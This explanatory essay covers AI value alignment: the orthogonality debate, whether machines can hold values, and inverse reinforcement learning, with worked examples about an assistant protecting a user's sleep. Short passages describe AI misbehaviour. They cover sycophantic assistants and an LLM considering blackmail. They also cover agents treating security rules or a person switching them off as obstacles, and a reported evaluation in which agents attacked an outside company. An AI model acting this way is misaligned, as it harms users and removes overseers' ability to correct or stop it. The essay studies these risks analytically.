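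If each of these four conditions had a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The numbers are invented, but a hope that depends on several conditions can be unreliable even when each condition is plausible. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which in his view lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

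Even a machine that discovered every moral truth would still have to find out what people care about. It might know that it is wrong to deceive Ana and that it ought to respect what matters to her, but moral truths would hardly include the fact that watching her brother's clips matters more to her than an hour's sleep.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, dispute what follows from the orthogonality thesis, without openly relying on moral realism. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction) combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like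 ours but greater, to escape human control, while the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal but never examines the goal. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon base their argument on what they call frames, the limits within which an agent treats things as relevant. An ordinary chess program processes nothing beyond its 64 squares, so it can't threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and recognize, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought could not also think that some things are more important than winning. Humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. It seems arbitrary to say that a greater intelligence would not do the same.

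Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but denies that it would usually change them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. One exception is if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser rewrote its goal, and offered 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then accept, because accepting would lead to more paperclips.

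Häggström answers the point about supposedly inaccessible thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. Intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", an intelligent Go machine will consider the statement that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, and reject it as false. This reply depends on words like "better" taking their meaning from the machine's own goal. Häggström concedes that the Tall Order would undermine that assumption, and that his appeal to stable final goals is then slightly circular.

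Müller and Cannon's own examples fit his account better than theirs. They describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. The adult looks beyond the frame of the board but doesn't acquire a new final goal, since she cared about the child before the game began. Similarly, their general who gives up a battle to win the war still wants to win the war. An agent can widen the frame to find more ways to serve its goals without asking whether those goals are worth serving. So one notion of intelligence seems to be enough for both premises.

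The reply is weaker for a machine without a single clear goal. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion about our final goals, and a system trained on many people's judgements might be similarly confused. Such a system could change through reflection, but it would have to judge the changes by standards it already had. If Ana's assistant started with some concern for both her rest and viewing time, further thought might lead it to favour either one. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, suggests that reflecting machines might settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they started.

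### The frame problem

Heylighen thinks an intelligence separated from values could not work at all. He starts from the same difficulty about relevance, which researchers call the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so looking one move ahead means checking 30 positions, two moves means 900, and three means 27,000. A game of about 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A computer 30 times as fast could look only one move further ahead.

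The number of possibilities is even larger outside chess. An answer of 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, has 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible versions. A machine can examine almost none of them, so something must direct its attention to the relevant ones before it examines any. Heylighen says values do this in living things, so that an animal notices food and danger and ignores most of the background.

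He argues that human text does the same for LLMs. They continue text in ways that are plausible given what people have written, rather than listing and scoring every possible answer. After "Killing innocent people is", a continuation that condemns the killing is far more likely than one that calls it a motor sport. If someone asks for a paperclip factory, he says, the model will not suggest human bodies as raw material, because nothing people write makes that plausible. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to LLMs, because they learn knowledge and values together.

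The argument shows that a capable machine needs some way of telling what matters for what it is doing, but not that this must be a human way. Heylighen's own examples include the bat, which uses echoes to tell insects from obstacles. Its attention serves a bat's needs and doesn't require any concern for fairness. AlphaGo, which Müller and Cannon count as superintelligent at Go, did not examine every sequence of moves. It needed a way to pick out moves that were promising for winning. A paperclip maker would similarly need to notice wire, electricity and people likely to interfere, and it could treat people as highly relevant without valuing them.

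Heylighen might answer that this works only in narrow tasks, and that the open world is too varied for a machine with one fixed goal. He is right that no such machine could compute the best possible plan, but it wouldn't have to. A company cannot list every obstacle to profit, yet it still pursues profit by trying what has worked before. A machine could likewise use rules of thumb learned from people, and choose among the results by a standard those people would reject.

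The human record is also less wholesome than the argument requires. Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the texts would include criminal plans, but people also write crime novels, court reports and propaganda, and a good predictor of text has to predict what a swindler would say as well as what a judge would. He accepts that a user may ask an LLM for bomb instructions, and that an LLM trying to save a user's job might think of blackmailing the boss. Developers have to train it to refuse. In these cases, as in Armstrong's example of the oracle, the same knowledge can be used for different purposes.

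His account is much stronger against the forecast. An LLM that first learns from human writing does not start with a random goal, and it picks up many ordinary human judgements along with its facts. Later training can pull it away from those judgements, though. Heylighen himself says that selection for usefulness favours systems that slavishly please their users, and that some users with unhealthy beliefs have become more extreme as a result. An assistant trained this way might know that Ana needs her sleep and still tell her that one more video will do no harm.

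## Whether a machine can value anything

An assistant can know that Ana needs her sleep and still tell her that one more video will do no harm. It then has some relation to what she values, but not the one she would want. People who argue about whether machines can "have values" often mean different relations by the phrase, so it helps to distinguish four.

A machine represents a value if it can predict the judgements of people who have that value. Given a description of one of Ana's evenings, for example, it can predict whether she will call the evening a good one the next morning. A swindler can represent his victims' values very well in this sense without sharing them.

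A machine is guided by a value if its behavior changes with the value, in the direction that serves it. One way to check this is to change only the value. If Ana gives up teaching and no longer minds late nights, an assistant guided by what she values stops reminding her of the time. The program that picks her videos may also react to her tiredness, but by showing clips that keep her watching, so it is not guided by concern for her sleep.

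A machine holds a value only if it pursues that value in different situations without being told to. Suppose Ana values sleep but asks only for a cheap flight. An assistant that shares this value would point out that a 5 a.m. departure means a short night.

Finally, a machine cares about a value if it has something at stake. When Ana sleeps badly for a month, she is worse off, and perhaps so is the brother who worries about her, but it is much less obvious that the assistant is.

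A machine or an organism can have one of these relations without the others. A thermostat is guided by a temperature setting but can't predict anyone's judgements. A bacterium swimming towards food has its life at stake but doesn't represent anyone's opinions. An argument that machines lack one relation may therefore be no evidence that they lack the others.

### The argument from self-maintenance

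The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought this kept them from understanding ordinary language, because much of what people say makes sense only to someone who cares about things. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio treated a similar lack as a design problem. They proposed giving robots something to lose by building them with soft, vulnerable bodies and making them keep their own internal states within safe limits.

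Heylighen explains why self-maintenance might matter so much. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, and it dies if it stops. Some conditions help this process and others threaten it, and he takes this difference to be the origin of good and bad. Organisms have evolved internal mechanisms that stop harmful actions before they prove fatal. He calls these "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain, fear and the social norms that people learn are also vicarious selectors. The organism doesn't combine them all into a single score.

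An LLM has no such process to protect. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but its staff and hardware provide them, and if the power fails, the program stops. The LLM's goals come from whoever types the request. Heylighen concludes that AI has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". He grants that LLMs can closely imitate human value judgements and implement the values of their designers or users, which amounts to representing those values and being guided by them. He denies that LLMs care about anything, and he seems to deny that they hold values too, since he says their preferences, unlike biological values, don't persist outside a conversation.

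An ordinary robot body would not change his mind, because it is made of hard, inert material and needs only a charged battery. He thinks nobody is ready to build a self-maintaining system as complex and sensitive as an organism, though he doesn't claim that only biological organisms can have experiences. The soft robots that Man and Damasio proposed would at least have some of the vulnerability he finds missing.

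Even if value began with self-maintenance, some values may no longer depend on it. People starve themselves for political causes, and soldiers have died to save unrelated friends. Heylighen could answer that such commitments grew out of mechanisms that evolved for survival. But then the link to survival is historical, and LLMs also have a history of selection. He describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection, in which training strengthens successful responses and weakens the rest.

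Organisms are selected for survival, whereas machines are selected for usefulness. This difference would explain why a machine's preferences have different content from an animal's, but not why they couldn't last as long or apply as widely. It does support the narrower claim that a machine loses nothing when it fails, which is a reason to doubt that the machine cares about a value, but not to doubt that it could hold one.

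Heylighen also points out that a conversation doesn't change the LLM itself. The numbers set during training stay fixed afterwards, so even if an LLM writes that a remark makes it anxious, the next user gets exactly the same system. If someone deletes the chat history, no trace of the upset survives. In a person, an upset affects hormones, muscle tension and digestion, and changes how she reacts later. This difference is real, but the lack of a trace doesn't show that nothing was at stake at the time. Someone who cannot form new memories can be hurt by an insult that she forgets within a minute. Heylighen would presumably point to what happens in her body during that minute, but his argument would then depend on the body rather than the trace.

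### Desires as good explanations

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed interpretationism, the position in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, one can ask what a machine wants without first settling what it is made of. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge how well such a hypothesis explains behaviour by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of situations it covers, and how easily people can derive the predictions.

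If a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to predict whether a friend will want coffee. Wanting is also an easy explanation to apply to a falling apple, but saying that the apple wants to reach the ground predicts nothing, because there is no independent way to tell when it wants to fall.

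Interpretationists also accept that people can be wrong about which explanation is good. A user of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might have felt sure that it had wishes, but treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes.

LLMs are harder to dismiss in this way. If a user tells one that Lu is a professor of French history and then asks about Lu, it might answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of these answers would involve the training data and a huge number of internal weights. Supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history is far easier and predicts many of the same answers. Even invented details can be consistent with each other. A model that places Lu at Harvard without evidence may then give Lu an office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything contradicted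 one another, interpretationists would stop attributing beliefs to it.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions. They do not claim that LLMs are conscious, and they note that on many philosophical views spiders and fish have desires too.

For another argument, they asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for him and describe him. It described "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who criticised the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. On a standard theory of language, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to someone. So either the model had such an intention, the theory needs changing, or the name referred to nobody.

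Most of this evidence concerns beliefs, or the intention behind a word. It is a further claim that a machine has desires about how someone's life should go, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, is more cautious about it. He chooses an approach that is generous to machines, Dennett's "intentional stance". An observer assumes that the system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. On this view, if the method yields many predictions that nobody could feasibly get another way, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

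In an informal test, ChatGPT told Frankish that the novelist Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and ChatGPT answered no. An observer who knew only that ChatGPT's developers had designed it to hold conversations could have predicted that it would give a suitable reply, but not what that reply would be.

Dennett adds that an observer should not attribute richer desires to a system than are needed to predict its behavior. A thermostat may count as wanting to keep something steady, but it can't tell rooms from other things, so it has no desires about rooms. Frankish concludes that LLMs have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

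Dennett's restriction matters for Ana. Suppose her assistant usually advises her to go to bed. It may want her to be rested, or it may want to give replies that people rate highly. Both hypotheses predict the same advice as long as people like hearing it. They predict different advice on a night when Ana makes it clear that she wants permission to stay up. If the assistant gives permission, the hypothesis that it wants her to be rested looks much weaker. An interpretationist can therefore treat what a machine wants as an empirical question, but a few friendly conversations won't answer it.

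### Inner states and steady conduct

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether LLMs have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for internal representations is quite strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

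A game of Othello can start with any of four moves. The researchers left games that began with one of them out of the training data, and the model did equally well in those games, so it had not just memorised what it had seen. A probe might still read information that doesn't affect what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein answer this objection with other studies, in which the output did depend on the internal states.

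In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much bolder view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, but they doubt that looking inside a network can establish what it thinks. Researchers might find that part of a network responds most strongly to an image they describe as a dog's snout. The description is their own, and something about the network would have to make it correct. The difficulty is probably worse with values, because a part of a network that responds to descriptions of kind acts could be tracking kindness, good manners or whatever people praise.

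Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. Some of the most striking evidence comes from coding agents, LLM-based systems that divide a large job into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. Such an agent can naturally be described as wanting to meet the user's specification, although the user supplied that goal. Goldstein and Levinstein add that current agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that training on human feedback produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, and no real deliberation about norms. An LLM may behave very differently when someone slightly rewords a question. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires.

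They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour.

Either reply might defend the claim that LLMs have desires, but neither would help Ana much. If desires change from one conversation to the next, an assistant that protects her sleep tonight may not want to tomorrow. And if the assistant's one steady goal is to please her, it does value something, but it doesn't value her sleep.

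### Whether desire needs pleasure

Cappelen and Dever take a simple account of desire from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This account doesn't mention feelings. A sceptic can object that someone who wants a thing is also disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened and displeasure when it doesn't, so LLMs have no desires if they can feel neither.

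Cappelen and Dever reply that people can want things without any such pleasure. A runner may want to complete another 50-kilometre race but take no pleasure in the thought of having done it. Even if desire does need pleasure, pleasure may matter mainly because it moves a creature to act, and some other state could do that in a machine. They also reverse the objection by arguing that if desire requires felt pleasure, and LLMs have desires, then LLMs feel pleasure.

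This last argument is valid, but it won't persuade a sceptic, who can start from the same link between desire and pleasure and conclude that LLMs have no desires because they feel nothing. Choosing between these conclusions requires independent evidence about desires or feelings. LLMs' statements about themselves are poor evidence. When Cappelen and Dever asked the chatbot Claude what it wanted besides answering questions, its list included understanding users and correcting its own mistakes. But an LLM learns from vast numbers of human conversations, and developers reward it for answers that people appreciate, so it would probably give such a list even if it wanted nothing. The case of the runner is more useful, because it suggests that a machine could pursue a value without feeling anything.

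Cappelen and Dever also argue that things can go better or worse for an LLM. If ChatGPT wants to answer questions, then deleting it or training it on misinformation thwarts that want. One objection is that these goals aren't really its own, since its developers trained them into it. Cappelen and Dever reply that parents instil interests in their children, and those interests still belong to the children. They allow that the well-being of LLMs might matter so little that it would almost never justify even a moderate harm to a human. They also say they are far less confident in their philosophical arguments than in the plain observation that ChatGPT understands questions.

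Cappelen and Dever disagree with Heylighen partly about what it takes for something to be at stake. They think a failed goal can be enough, even if whoever had the goal never notices. For instance, they think a person's life can go worse because a project of hers fails after her death. Heylighen thinks a situation is good or bad for a system only if it can help or threaten the process that keeps the system existing.

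If failing at a goal is enough to give a machine a stake, then for a machine, holding a value is the same as caring about it. If a stake requires self-maintenance, no present LLM cares about anything. More observations of LLMs may not settle which view is right, because both sides could agree about everything an LLM does and still disagree about what counts as a stake.

### From no drive to no danger

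Heylighen concludes that people should not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them. Animals that had to compete for resources evolved a drive to dominate, and he thinks the same instinct explains the many coups and poisonings in human history. AI systems have not gone through that competition, since people select them for being useful. This is a fairly good reason not to expect a machine to seek power for its own sake.

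However, a goal can be dangerous even if the machine pursuing it has no cravings. The program that picks Ana's videos has no drive to survive, but it can still ruin her sleep. The lack of an inherent drive removes one source of danger, but Heylighen accepts that people can still give a machine bad goals and that a machine can choose bad means to good ones.

Selecting for usefulness could even lead an agent to choose worse means. Users prefer an agent that gets past a failed test or a missing file to one that gives up. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles might treat a security rule, or a person about to switch it off, as another obstacle. It does not need to value its own survival to treat the person this way, only to recognise that it can't finish the job once it is off.

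An agent that deals only with the obstacle in front of it avoids Heylighen's objection that no machine could eliminate everything that might get in its way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that had attacked an outside company during an evaluation, and an agent would not need an inherent drive to do that.

### Which relations value learning needs

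Value learning requires a machine that represents values, because a system that cannot predict what Ana would call a good night cannot aim for one. The machine must also be guided by those values. Otherwise it might resemble the swindler, who understands his victims' values and uses that understanding against them.

The more a machine does without instructions, the more fully it must hold a value. An app that locks one feed at midnight needs only a setting. An AGI that booked Ana's travel, answered her messages and planned her week would affect her sleep in ways nobody had listed, so it would have to consider her sleep in each new task. For value learning, then, the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein matters much more than whether desire needs pleasure.

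Holding "sleep matters more than videos" as a fixed goal would be risky, though. If the goal was wrong from the start, or if Ana's values changed, the machine would keep applying it everywhere. Daniel Dewey's design for value learning avoids this by giving the agent the lasting aim of serving whichever utility function the evidence supports. The machine would aim to serve what Ana values, guided by its current estimate of what that is.

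A machine does not have to care about anything to understand human values, unless Haugeland was right that understanding depends on caring. If machines with nothing at stake predicted human judgements well in familiar cases but failed wherever people rely on knowing what it is like to be tired or ashamed, that would be one sign that he was right.

Caring matters more for questions about how people should treat machines. If something is at stake for a machine, people might wrong it by deleting or retraining it. Caring may also matter for whether a machine can be a moral agent, since on one view that Cappelen and Dever discuss, only a being that blame can harm can act for moral reasons. Ana might want to know whether her assistant cares how she is, but even if it doesn't, it could learn that she values her sleep and act on that in every task.

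## Inferring values from behaviour

Ana's assistant can protect her sleep without caring about it, but it has to find out how much her sleep matters to her. The most readily available evidence is her phone log. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the main technique for inferring values from such a record. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from the policy and searching for a reward function that would explain it.

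Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. Researchers have since used IRL for two purposes, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains. One is to copy skilled behaviour. A program that learns to drive from a human driver needs a reward function that makes it drive well, even if that function doesn't match what the driver wanted. The other is to find out what someone wants, which requires the correct reward function.

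Any IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function leads to behaviour, in order to infer the reward function from the behaviour observed. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally. Even then, more than one reward function fits. For example, if every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits any behaviour. Early methods chose the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

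The assumption of optimality also fits Ana badly. If she always picked the best option, she would sometimes choose the feed and sometimes sleep only if she valued them equally. Valuing them equally wouldn't explain why she chooses the feed on eight evenings out of ten.

### The usual assumption, applied to Ana

Most later work assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, but don't always choose the best one. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how rational the chooser is. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, while someone with a very large β almost always takes the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the formula developers use to train chatbots on people's choices.

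For Ana's two options, dividing one probability by the other gives

P(feed) / P(sleep) = exp(β(R_feed − R_sleep)).

She chooses the feed 8 times in 10, so the left side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and β(R_feed − R_sleep) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If β is 1, she prefers the feed by 1.39. If β is 2, she prefers it by about 0.69. But if β is −1, she prefers sleep by 1.39.

A negative β describes someone who picks the worse option more often. That would be a strange description of Ana's whole life, but less strange for a tired person after midnight with a feed that plays the next video automatically. Watching her for longer would not reveal the sign of β. If she chose the feed on 800 evenings out of 1,000, the assistant could estimate the product of β and the difference in reward very accurately, but still could not tell whether β was positive or negative.

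The assistant's designers could require β to be positive, as users of this model normally do. They would then assume that Ana tends to choose what she values, which is in doubt on her late evenings.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the trouble with β is one case of a general problem. In their model, a planner p turns a person's reward function R into her policy π. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

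Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Ana's complete behaviour is therefore compatible with her valuing sleep, the feed, or the number of spoons in her kitchen, depending on which planner she is assumed to have.

Three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, fit every policy:

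- Ana values nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner just produces what she does.
- Ana values exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1 and every other action earns 0, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Ana values the opposite of what she does. Each action she takes earns −1 and every other action earns 0, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

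No observation of her behaviour can rule out the second account, in which she has never made a mistake, or the third, in which everything she has done was a mistake.

An assistant that knows it is ignorant might try to play safe. The result also limits how well this can work. The regret of a policy is the reward it forgoes compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π the assistant might follow,

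max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose it can only lock the feed or leave it on, and each act earns a reward between −1 and 1. The worst regret possible is 2, which occurs if it locks the feed when locking earns −1 and leaving it on earns 1. An assistant that tosses a coin every night averages 0 where the best act earns 1, so its regret is 1 whichever act is right. No policy guarantees a lower regret. The bound doesn't imply that the worst case is likely.

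### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that "Ana likes her sleep but is weak-willed at night" is no simpler than the degenerate accounts. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

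Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million characters long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces her policy, so the pair is itself a program for that policy and can't be much shorter than a million characters. But adding a few lines to the policy program, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program outputs", makes a degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be.

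A reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about what is rational, probably needs to be longer, because it has to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, between cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A reasonable pair would depend on how these disagreements are resolved, which the policy alone doesn't determine.

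Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. Proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", which would already solve most of the problem. Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. In any planner-reward pair, reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs again before it plans leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. So even if the reasonable account of Ana were the shortest, an account in which she wants the exact opposite would be almost as short.

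They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that can't be derived from observation. For example, the assistant's designers might assume that what Ana chooses at noon for the coming night is a better guide than what she chooses at midnight. Suppose that at noon she sets the lock on 9 days out of 10. With β equal to 1 at noon, she prefers sleep by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If the rewards stay the same, her β at midnight must be about −0.63, because −0.63 × −2.20 ≈ 1.39. With that one assumption, the designers can use the data to estimate both what she values and how badly she chooses when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, something like this one, could let a machine infer the rest given enough data.

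People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions of this kind. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem too obvious to mention, and programmers who correct "obvious" errors in their data may build them in without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand.

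### How far the result reaches

The theorem is about an observer who sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate what such an observer might miss. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm Bob by losing to him, she may have judged from his manner that he will probably win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in.

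If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to see whether it calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner, as long as a variable labelled "probability of winning" really stood for that. For a human, the evidence would have to come from the brain, where nothing has a label. Watching Alice on other nights would help in practice, for example when she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets such a night already relies on many normative assumptions.

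The theorem still applies if Ana's remarks are added to the log, because speech is also behaviour. A planner could make her say "I value my sleep" whatever she values. Inferring her values from her remarks therefore requires assuming that people usually say such things because they are true. This assumption is milder than assuming that all her choices are rational, and it can be checked.

The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language. In a language designed so that the single character "0" stands for the reasonable account of Ana, that account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which building the degenerate pairs takes little extra code, and they admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. This gap in the proof is real, but it does little to solve the problem, because whoever designed the special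 language would already need to know the right account and would have built a normative assumption into the language.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not some combinations of them, such as one that treats Ana as wanting nothing on some occasions and as perfectly rational on others.

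So the theorem shows that a machine can't learn values from behaviour if its only assumption is a preference for simplicity. It doesn't show that IRL fails when the assumptions are good, or how good they have to be. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can perform well on many well-specified problems.

### How much a wrong assumption distorts the result

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask what happens when a method assumes one behavioural model and the person follows another. They first need to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change which policy is better. Rewards of 0.01 for sleep and −0.01 for the feed are also numerically close to the reverse, but lead to opposite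 choices. They instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They call a model robust to a particular error, up to some limit, if every reward function it could infer from the resulting data lies within that limit of the true one.

If the Boltzmann model is correct, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a reward function gives Ana five extra points when she picks up her phone and takes them away when she puts it down. If rewards aren't discounted for delay, her total over an evening is the same, and so is her behaviour. Nobody can tell from her log whether these points exist, but they don't affect which policy is best for her.

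Models of how people choose differ in how much error they tolerate. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the assumption of optimality is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. A third common model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, falls in between. One weakness of assuming optimality is that the data then contain only best choices. If Ana always chose the feed, the data would not show whether she ranked reading above sleep.

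In the later analysis, the Boltzmann model is also robust to a wrong value of β, as long as β is positive. The calculation for Ana shows why, since changing β from 1 to 2 halves her preference for the feed but doesn't reverse it. Skalse and Abate found no such robustness to a wrong discount rate (how much less a person counts a reward because it comes later) or to a wrong account of what the person's actions lead to.

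The benefits of Ana's sleep arrive the next day, so her discount rate matters. Suppose β is 1 and the feed is worth 2 to her tonight. Her choices then imply that at midnight she values sleep at 2 − 1.39 = 0.61. If she gives tomorrow full weight, sleep is worth 0.61 to her, and the feed is better. If she gives tomorrow only a fifth of full weight, sleep is worth about 3.07, and the feed is worse. Most IRL methods assume that people discount by the same fraction for each day of delay, but a large body of research suggests that they are especially impatient about the immediate future.

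Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their definition of robustness is demanding, since a model fails if it produces a large error for even one possible reward function, so typical errors could be smaller. But they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong ones could produce large errors in practice. The errors shrank as the models improved, so a model of Ana's impatience can be useful without being perfect.

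A method can also be wrong about what the person could have done. If Ana's neighbours had a party on four of the eight evenings, she couldn't have slept on those nights, and her choice of the feed over lying awake is little evidence of how she ranks the feed against sleep. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that mistakes about the available options are sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

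Designers could instead have a program learn how people plan from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties. If the program learns both together from a single record, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again.

### Learning several values from demonstrations

More recent methods try to recover several named values and their relative importance instead of a single score. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two parts. A program first learns what each value means in a given setting from experts' judgements of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent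 gives each value.

In one of their examples, a driver chooses between two routes across a city. The short route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, she rates the short route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to her and the short route is more efficient. A method that inferred her main value from this choice alone would wrongly conclude that it was sustainability.

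They tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives whatever the consequences). The program recovered the weights almost exactly, inferring 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Given two random courses of action, it correctly predicted the agent's preference more than 99 per cent of the time.

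The other setting used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values. The program learned to choose the same routes as the agents, but some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
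| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The errors arise because cars also use less fuel on faster roads, so sustainability and efficiency usually favour the same route. The agent in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, but its routes look just like those of an agent that cares a little. As long as the roads and cars stay the same, the mistake doesn't harm the agent. If electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel, a system using the inferred weights might send the agent on slower journeys for the sake of sustainability, which the agent doesn't value.

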